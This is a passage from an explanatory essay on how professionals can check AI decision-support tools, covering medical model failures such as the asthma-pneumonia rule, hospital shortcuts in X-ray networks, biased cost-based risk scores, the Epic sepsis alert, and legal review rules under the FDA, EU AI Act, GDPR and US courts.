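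| Invented figures | Right recommendations accepted (of 900) | Wrong ones rejected (of 100) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| One adviser | 810 | 58 | 868 |
| Two opposed advisers | 756 | 84 | 840 |

With debates, people catch 26 more wrong recommendations than with a single adviser, but they also reject 54 more right ones. Debates are therefore better only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. Giving both sides equal time makes weak recommendations easier to catch, but it also makes strong ones look more doubtful than they are.

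Debate therefore suits a small number of decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as whether to stop a family's only income. A caseworker could ask one session for the best case for stopping the payments and a separate session for the best case against, then show each the other's argument and ask for a reply. This takes four messages and several minutes of reading. She should require a page number for every claim about the file, because she can open the file and check, unlike the judges in these experiments.

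## Errors that questioning the rationale tends to miss

A caseworker can check a claim about one applicant by opening the file, but she can't learn from it whether the tool is any good. A tool may cite accurate facts that did determine its output and still predict the wrong thing or work badly where she uses it. The best-documented examples come from medicine, where researchers could compare a tool's outputs with patients' records.

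### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. A less accurate system had learned readable rules from the project's records, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same thing.

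The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the project was meant to use the predictions to decide who needed a hospital bed. An asthma patient sent home because of her low risk score would lose the care that had made patients like her look safe.

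An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have caught this, because the patients in the test data had received the same care. The model was valid for predicting deaths under usual treatment, but not for deciding who could go without that treatment. In his 2022 slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says a later version is a good model for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

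Asking what treatment these patients received exposes the error. Someone thought to ask because the rule was readable and obviously odd, but other patterns are easier to miss. When Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on the old records of 9,847 patients, it again counted asthma as lowering the risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect the same cause, since such patients may get care earlier. The original project hadn't noticed the two new patterns, and a busy doctor might well overlook "history of chest pain" in a list of reasons for a low score.

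The project could have fixed how the neural networks handled asthma, but it rejected them because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. It used a simpler statistical model whose asthma weight could be changed by hand, but somebody still had to choose the new weight. A weight of zero would treat asthma patients like everyone else, although their risk is much higher without hospital care.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

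In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured performance by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

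A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals mixed together. Its AUC was much lower on each hospital's X-rays separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. On X-rays from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

The mixture was easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. A model could score well by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network could distinguish the two hospitals' X-rays more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right.

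To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues put together sets of X-rays with the same overall rate of pneumonia, but varied the rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on their X-rays and 0.732 on Indiana's. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the shortcut raised the network's score on their X-rays to 0.899 but lowered its score on Indiana's to 0.641.

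A radiologist looking at one X-ray would have had trouble discovering that the network was using clues about which hospital the image came from. Even if a heat map highlighted the lungs, the highlighted area could reflect the scanner more than the disease, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. It would have helped more to ask where the X-rays came from, how common pneumonia was at each hospital, and how well the network performed within each one.

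Training a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network distinguished the two departments' portable X-rays without error. The researchers noticed the visible differences between the two sets of images only when they inspected them by hand.

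These were research models, but the same kind of mistake recurred when researchers rushed to detect COVID-19 on X-rays. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021) reports that most of the published papers took their non-COVID images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model could score well on such data by telling adults from children.

Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a model might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. This shortcut would work in any hospital for patients who already have a tube, but it would fail for untreated patients, who still need the diagnosis.

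### Predicting cost instead of need

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used commercial score by comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The system automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for this help. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

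The tool predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its developers had treated as a measure of need. This was a reasonable choice. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient summary of someone's health needs and is available in many data sets. But unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A sicker Black patient could therefore get the same score as a healthier White one.

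Suppose a doctor asks why a patient has a low score. A faithful answer might be that the patient made few visits last year and had low bills. The doctor could confirm this and might reasonably conclude that the patient is doing well. To find the error, she would have to ask what the score predicts. Even a test on local patients could have reassured her if it compared the scores with later costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health for each group.

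"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimates that removing the algorithm's racial disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

### The sepsis alert that came too late

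Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning built into Epic Systems' record software before anyone outside the company had tested it adequately. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. External validation means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than where its developers built it. The developer had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It still raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those alerts were right.

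Much of the gap came from how each side defined success. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the developer had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

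Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. An accurate explanation of a high score might therefore include an antibiotic order, which any doctor would accept as a sign of infection. But the doctor who placed the order already suspected infection, so she learns little from the alert. A better measure is how often the tool flags patients before staff suspect anything. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in Michigan, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly.

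Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version still did better when the study counted only warnings that came before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. A better tool followed public criticism, but more than 100 organisations still used the original as of August 2025.

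Even with the new version, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct when the alert was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, the evaluation excluded 30% of sepsis cases because those patients became septic within an hour of arrival, before they had the blood count that the model needs to give a reliable score.

### The same alert in two hospitals

How often a tool's alerts are right depends partly on how common the condition is among the patients it is used on. Suppose a tool has a *sensitivity* of 0.8, meaning it flags 80% of patients who have an infection, and a *specificity* of 0.9, meaning it gives no alert for 90% of patients who don't. Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

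| Invented figures, per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the infection | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 40 |
| False alerts | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 30% |

The share of alerts that are right is called the *positive predictive value*. With p as the proportion of patients who have the condition, it is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

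The tool may cite a patient's fever and high lactate in either hospital. The two rationales can be identically worded and equally faithful, but the alert is probably right in hospital A and probably wrong in hospital B. Asking about the patient's lactate won't reveal the difference.

A user who knows the local infection rate can do the calculation in her head. An alert multiplies the odds of infection by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1 in hospital A and from 1:19 to 8:19 in hospital B.

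This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same everywhere, and the 2026 sepsis results show that they may not:

| New sepsis model, set to catch 60% of cases | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | Alerts that were right | Score that triggered an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 29 |
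| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 35 |

The model raised far fewer false alarms at MetroHealth than at Michigan, so its alerts were right more often. The simple calculation would predict the opposite, because MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's sepsis rate. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on sepsis that starts before patients reach hospital, and that specialist centres such as Michigan have more complicated patients. A hospital has to measure how often its own alerts are right, because it can't work this out from its own sepsis rate and another hospital's sensitivity.

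The last column shows that a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. Users may also read the score as a probability, which is safe only if the tool is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the condition. A high AUC doesn't guarantee this, because the AUC depends only on how the tool ranks patients. A fault that halved every score would make every probability wrong without changing the AUC.

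Published figures can also differ because of what researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were right when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but the AUC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were right when they used every score. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so the lower figures are closer to what a nurse who responds to single scores would see.

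### Who can check what

A single professional at the point of decision can do very few of the checks that would have caught these errors.

| Check | What it should establish | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What outcome the tool learned to predict, and how the developers measured it | The developer knows, and a buyer can insist on an answer |
| Data | Which people the records came from, when, and how staff treated them | The developer, with questions from people who know the work |
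| Local validation | How many cases the tool catches here, and how many of its alerts are right | Analysts with access to the organisation's records |
| Calibration | Whether a stated 30% risk means 30% here | The same analysts |
| Results by subgroup | Whether the tool fails particular groups | The same analysts, with someone who knows how the outcome measure might be biased |
| Logged disagreements | Who was right when staff rejected the advice | Staff record them, and someone else follows up the outcomes |

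The law determines how much a developer must disclose about the first two. The Ghent physicians who wanted trials and peer review of tools were asking for the kind of evidence in the middle rows, which they could not get by questioning a tool.

Even a small local validation can be informative. If reviewers examine 100 alerts and find that 30 were correct, the true share is probably between about 21% and 40%. That range is narrow enough to tell hospital B from hospital A. Missed cases take more work to find. In hospital B, the tool raises no alert for 865 of the 1,000 patients, and only 10 of those 865 have the infection, so reviewing 100 of them would turn up about one missed case. The reviewers also shouldn't know what the tool recommended, because that may influence their verdicts.

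Ideally, the organisation first records the tool's outputs without showing them to staff. Once staff see the alerts, they may order more tests and treatment for flagged patients, and the extra diagnoses can make the tool look more accurate. Wong and colleagues couldn't do this with the new sepsis model because the hospitals already depended on such alerts. However, sepsis rates didn't rise after the hospitals switched to the new model.

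A subgroup check can miss errors if it measures the outcome poorly. The 2026 study found no sign that the sepsis model worked unusually badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. But it counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the overlooked patients would be counted as not having it, and the check would miss the model's failure to flag them.

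Logged disagreements have a similar gap. They show who was right when a caseworker and a tool differed, but not how often the two agreed and were both wrong. Some outcomes also can't be observed. If a lender follows a recommendation to refuse a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. To cover both gaps, an organisation can have someone independently review a random sample of cases, including those where the professional and the tool agreed.

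Before relying on a tool, a professional can still ask for the date and results of its last local test, and compare what it predicts with what she is deciding. For example, a tool that predicts who will be arrested doesn't necessarily predict who will commit a crime. If nobody can tell her what the tool predicts, a good explanation of a particular output shouldn't reassure her.

### Does proven reliability make understanding unnecessary?

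Since testing did so much of the work in these cases, one might conclude that users don't need to understand a tool at all. London (2019) and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, defend versions of this view. Combined, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A doctor is justified in using a treatment if good evidence shows that it works, even if nobody knows why it does.
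2. Accounts of why treatments work have often been wrong, so a convincing mechanism is weaker evidence than a careful test.
3. Careful testing and a record of successful use can show that an opaque tool is reliable.
4. A doctor needs no better justification for believing a tool's output than for believing that a treatment works.
5. She can therefore be justified in believing the output of a proven tool without understanding how the tool reached it.

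The opening premises are largely sound. Aspirin supports the first, and the glucose example supports the second, because the rule kept working after its explanation, that bacteria eat glucose, was discredited. The third is true in principle, but hundreds of hospitals had adopted the sepsis model without such evidence. "Proven" often means that the developer has tested the tool on its own data.

For *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding*, Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 German medical students. All of them wanted scientific proof of a tool's benefit, but they disagreed about whether this was enough. Some thought it was, because a doctor should choose whatever does the least harm on average. Others thought a doctor must also understand the tool well enough to judge its output for the individual patient.

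#### Changed populations

One objection is that reliability in one population doesn't carry over to another, as the X-ray networks showed. A defender of the argument can reply that this calls for another test rather than an explanation. The test in Indiana did reveal the problem, and the heat maps available at the time were too inexact to rely on. But someone who knows that a network uses the metal token can predict, before it misreads anyone's X-ray, that it will fail in a hospital with different tokens. She also knows to test it again when the hospital buys a new scanner.

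The asthma rule is a harder case for the argument, because using the tool would have changed how hospitals treated patients. The model had a good record, but the only direct way to test it for the new use was to send home the patients it rated low-risk and see who died. A defender can fairly reply that the argument never supported this use, because nobody had proved the model reliable for it. Still, people found the danger by reading the rule, without harming anyone.

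#### Unusual patients

A tool can be accurate on average and still fail for everyone in a small group. Suppose a tool is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of the 1,000 have a rare blood disorder. The tool could be wrong about all 20. Testing it separately on such patients helps, but there may be too few of them. If a tool is wrong for 10% of a group, a test on 30 members would still show no errors about 4% of the time.

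Drug trials also often leave out unusual patients, so doctors have to extrapolate. A doctor who knows how a drug leaves the body has some basis for lowering the dose when a patient's kidneys are failing, but with an opaque tool she may have none. An explanation of the output won't necessarily help, because the patient's disorder may not be among the inputs. It is safer to treat the tool as untested for this patient and decide on other evidence.

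#### The people who use the tool

Professionals can still make unreliable decisions with a reliable tool. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) describes a system in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more arrests than the dispatchers, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts didn't recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't.

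The system gave no reasons, and Hildt thinks this may have made dispatchers reluctant to follow it. She also mentions poor training and the many false alerts, and no study has established which of these mattered. The trial supports testing the tool and its users together, but it doesn't show that explanations would have helped, and the experiments on explanations give little reason to assume they would have.

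#### Values built into a recommendation

A recommendation usually combines a prediction with a judgement about what matters. Setting a sepsis alert to catch 60% of cases means accepting missing the other 40% in return for fewer false alarms. Evidence that the alert reliably catches 60% of cases can't show that this is the right balance between missed cases and false alarms.

The judgement may also serve someone other than the patient. Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, studied a vendor of electronic health records that secretly added a function designed to promote sales of extended-release opioids. While the function ran, from 2016 to spring 2019, physicians who used the software made more opioid claims than a comparison group, and they remained more likely to prescribe opioids after it was gone. A physician who asked why the software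 suggested treating a patient's pain could have received a sensible medical answer that did not reveal the sales motive.

Durán and Jongsma allow for part of this objection, because they separate being justified in believing an output from being justified in acting on it. Their defence of opaque tools covers the belief. A readable formula wouldn't settle the matter either, since it can predict cost just as well as an opaque one. Users need to know who chose the target and the alert threshold, and who paid for the tool. It also helps if the software shows its prediction separately from its advice. Dr. Parker could then accept PE-TER's estimate of the risk from the clot and still decide against blood thinners, because her patient is more afraid of another bleed.

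## What the law requires professionals to be able to review

Professionals often need information that only the developer has, such as what a tool predicts and who chose its alert threshold. The law can make the developer provide some of it. The main American and European rules require documents, displays and explanations, but they don't require software to answer questions in conversation. Each rule serves a different person: the treating doctor, whoever oversees the tool, the applicant the decision affects, or the judge.

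### Medical software in the United States

Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device in the United States, and its maker may then have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software through section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

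1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling her to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

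The fourth condition largely replaces the regulator's check with the doctor's. A tool that fails it can still be legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

The FDA explains how it reads the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with changes on 29 January. For the fourth condition, it recommends that the software or its labelling give the doctor:

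- the tool's purpose, and the professionals and patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, with enough about the data and results for her to judge whether they apply to her patients
- relevant facts about the patient in front of her, including any missing or unexpected inputs

The "basis" of a recommendation is much broader than an explanation of why it was made, and includes validation evidence. The guidance isn't binding, so a maker can use another approach that meets the statute.

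The FDA doesn't think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. It cites *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which is stronger under time pressure.

The 2026 revision is more lenient about tools that give a single answer. These still fail the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against them if only one answer is clinically appropriate and they meet the other conditions. This can include tools that give a single risk score.

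#### Three tools under the fourth condition

A rule-based tool can meet the requirement fairly easily. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease based on practice guidelines. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and reports any expected input that was missing. A doctor can trace each option to a published source, which MYCIN's users couldn't do when it gave a rule without the reason behind it. MYCIN would probably fail today, partly because of those missing reasons and partly because severe infections often leave little time to review a recommendation.

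An opaque score fails the review requirement if its developer discloses too little. In another of the FDA's examples, software analyses a woman's records and latest mammogram report, then lists follow-up options. It fails because the doctor can't tell which facts it considers, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. This is so even though the developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and the decision isn't urgent.

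The maker could fix all three problems and keep the same opaque model. The guidance explicitly allows for machine learning and proprietary software. But the list of influential variables might come from a post-hoc explanation, and the FDA's recommendations don't include a test of whether such a list accurately reflects the model. A maker could therefore meet the recommendations with a chart that misleads a doctor about the model.

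Whether the FDA enforces its device rules can also depend on the software's intended use. The agency doesn't intend to enforce them against a score that uses accepted clinical data to predict heart problems at some point in the future, but it does intend to enforce them against one that predicts heart problems within 24 hours. A sepsis alarm is also a device.

The position on chatbots is less definite. At a public meeting recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official said that a tool using a language model "may meet" the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables independent review. That statement only restates the condition, so the condition has to be applied case by case.

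Suppose Dr. Parker asks an invented medical chatbot about her patient with the small lung clot, and it lists three options. If it cites a dated guideline, shows which facts it matched to the criteria, and warns that nobody entered the patient's kidney function, she can check its sources and inputs. If it only answers her follow-up questions, she is reviewing generated text that may not describe how it reached its answer. The first version has a good case for passing as long as its maker also supplies the test results. An open-ended chatbot makes that harder, because the maker would have to show how well it performs on a huge variety of questions. (A general chatbot may fall outside these rules altogether, because whether software is a device depends on its intended use.)

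#### Whether doctors can actually do the review

The statute's criterion is the software's purpose, and the maker doesn't have to prove that doctors catch errors. The FDA says that some developers may need to test how people use the tool, but at the same meeting its official said it had no specific recommendations on what such testing could show. This is a serious weakness because, in the experiments on loans and skin cancer, people given more explanation often accepted more wrong advice, and the recommended disclosures would not reveal that.

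The FDA may ask for more from generative AI that counts as a device. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August discussion paper in which the agency considers testing these systems somewhat as medicine assesses clinicians, for example with simulated patients or on real cases without letting the output affect care. The FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026 and stresses that the paper is not guidance. These tests would measure the quality of the answers, but a hospital would still need to find out whether its doctors notice the bad ones.

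### Oversight and explanations in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for credit scoring, benefit decisions and medical diagnosis. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Whoever oversees a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

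A chat window could help a caseworker interpret an output, but it wouldn't satisfy Article 14 by itself. The chatbot can't give her authority to overrule the tool, and its answers about the tool's limits may be wrong. Explanations also won't solve the problem if her manager treats every override as a mistake.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them. For uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit and benefits, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

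Article 86 gives a person the right to ask for a clear explanation when an organisation bases a decision about her on the output of a listed high-risk system and she believes the decision significantly harms her. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions that a person made with the system's help. It doesn't cover most diagnostic tools, which are high-risk because they are medical devices, not because the Act lists their use.

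A refused applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The right applies only if a system is high-risk, and the European Commission's original Omnibus proposal delayed the rules that define which systems are. The position is less than clear because the proposal didn't delay the chapter containing Article 86, which is separate from the one containing the high-risk duties.

#### What a credit agency had to explain

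The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and already has some similar requirements. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions, the person affected can usually demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

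These rules can apply even when a human makes the final decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. The rules may therefore still apply when a loan officer signs every refusal but almost never departs from the score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the person can ask for. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet had made the assessment and wouldn't adequately explain it. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her personal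 data it used and how.

The word "actually" brings this close to a requirement of faithfulness. A plausible paragraph from a language model wouldn't satisfy it unless the paragraph described what the scoring system did. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough either, because the customer couldn't understand it. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

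That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual test. For example, an agency could re-run the model and tell a customer that she would have passed with one missed payment instead of three. A chat layer could deliver this answer if somebody had checked it against the run, but the answer would still have the usual limits of a counterfactual test.

Under the ruling, a company can't refuse access just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A regulator may therefore see more than the customer. The court that issued the ruling also rejected an Austrian provision that excluded access as a general rule in such cases. The ruling gives no separate right to the loan officer who has to work with the score.

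### A secret score in a criminal court

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered how much a defendant may see of a tool that influences his sentence. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included high risk scores from COMPAS, whose formula is secret. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

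Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy without knowing how COMPAS weighed the facts. The court disagreed because he could see the scores and correct the answers and public records behind them. That would have let him catch somebody else's conviction in his file, but not an error in how COMPAS weighed the facts. He also objected to the use of gender, and neither he nor the court could see how much it affected the scores.

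The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin, and that some studies suggested the tool rated minority offenders as higher-risk too often.

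A judge can learn from these warnings what she doesn't know, but not how to adjust for it. If scores are too high for some defendants, she can't tell whether the defendant before her is one of them, or how much to discount his score. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said he would have given him the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but he hadn't recorded a sentence before seeing the scores, and people can't reliably tell what influenced them.

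### Machine evidence without a witness

Federal courts in the United States screen expert testimony under Rule 702, which requires an expert's opinion to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements when a party offers a machine's conclusions without an expert to present them. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the rule-makers' example of an AI diagnostic report offered to prove that a physician missed a diagnosis.

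The proposal is not law. The evidence rules committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting. After public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is now more than three years away. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the committee planned a small conference on the proposal for autumn 2026.

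The American Bar Association opposes the rule because it believes existing rules on expert testimony already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics fear that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If she is right, the rule would at least close a gap, but it would have the judge decide whether the method is reliable enough to admit and wouldn't give the other side a witness to question.

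### What cross-examination adds

In cross-examination, the opposing side's lawyer questions a witness who has sworn to tell the truth, in front of the people deciding the case. The lawyer is looking for faults, chooses the questions and can confront the witness with documents or with what the witness said earlier. A witness who lies risks prosecution. A chatbot's user also chooses the questions, but the chatbot faces no penalty for a false answer, and a user who hopes to finish quickly may not look hard for faults.

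Cross-examination can also expose mistakes by the people who operate a machine. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), prosecutors in a drink-driving case relied on a laboratory report of the driver's blood alcohol, but called another analyst from the laboratory to testify instead of the one who had signed it. The state's highest court thought the analyst who signed the report had merely copied down a machine's result. The US Supreme Court held that the defendant had a right to question that analyst. Questioning him might have revealed whether he had followed the procedure, or why the laboratory had put him on unpaid leave.

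| Rule | Who can review | What she can see | What cross-examination would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth condition | The doctor | Inputs, sources, test results | An opponent looking for faults |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the tool | Its limits and output, with the power to override | Sworn answers from the developer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision | Follow-up questions to whoever decided |
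| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected | The logic actually applied to her data | A chance to test that account in public |
| *State v. Loomis* | The defendant | His answers, records and scores | The weights, if a court made the developer disclose them |
| Proposed Rule 707 | The judge | Evidence that the method is reliable | Questions about how someone used it in this case |

A tester can run a counterfactual test on a machine, which is impossible with a witness. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Roth argued that courts need safeguards suited to machines, including access to the software before trial. For a secret score like the one in *Loomis*, this access would probably be more useful than an hour of questioning a company representative. But someone should still question the people who chose the data and entered the facts.

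### A record of the check

A record should let another person see whether a professional reviewed a recommendation or just approved it. A log of the tool's output doesn't show this, and neither does a ticked box beside "I have reviewed this". At a minimum, the record needs to include the question the professional asked, the evidence she consulted outside the tool, and her reason for accepting or overriding the recommendation. None of the rules above requires a record in this form, although Wisconsin's requirement for independent reasons comes close to the last item.

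Her first judgement belongs in it too, saved before she sees the recommendation, along with the version of the tool and the facts it received. Here are two invented records of the rent-support case:

| Entry | Shows very little | Shows review |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | None | Approve. Saved at 10:05, before opening the recommendation |
| Recommendation | Reject | Reject, savings of £9,000. Tool version, date and a copy of the input attached |
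| Question asked | "Are you sure?" | "Which payments make up the savings, and which rule applies to them?" |
| Evidence outside the tool | The tool's explanation | Page 4 of the file, the bank statement, and the section on compensation payments |
| Reason | "Agree with the AI" | Accepted. £8,500 is compensation, but the scheme disregards it for only one year and she received it three years ago |

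The record shows that the second caseworker changed her mind because of a rule and a date. An auditor can read the same pages and disagree. The auditor can also see that if a payment had been received six months ago, it would have supported approval.

The entries can be short. A doctor who rejects a kidney warning might write "Repeat creatinine normal; first sample mislabelled", with the number of the new test. If the decision is urgent, she can finish the record afterwards, as long as she notes in it that she did.

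The form should ask for a reason whether the professional accepts or overrides the recommendation. If only overrides need a reason, accepting is quicker, and the organisation learns nothing about the wrong recommendations its staff accepted. Auditors should also open the cited evidence in a random sample of records, because a language model can complete the form without anyone having looked at the evidence.
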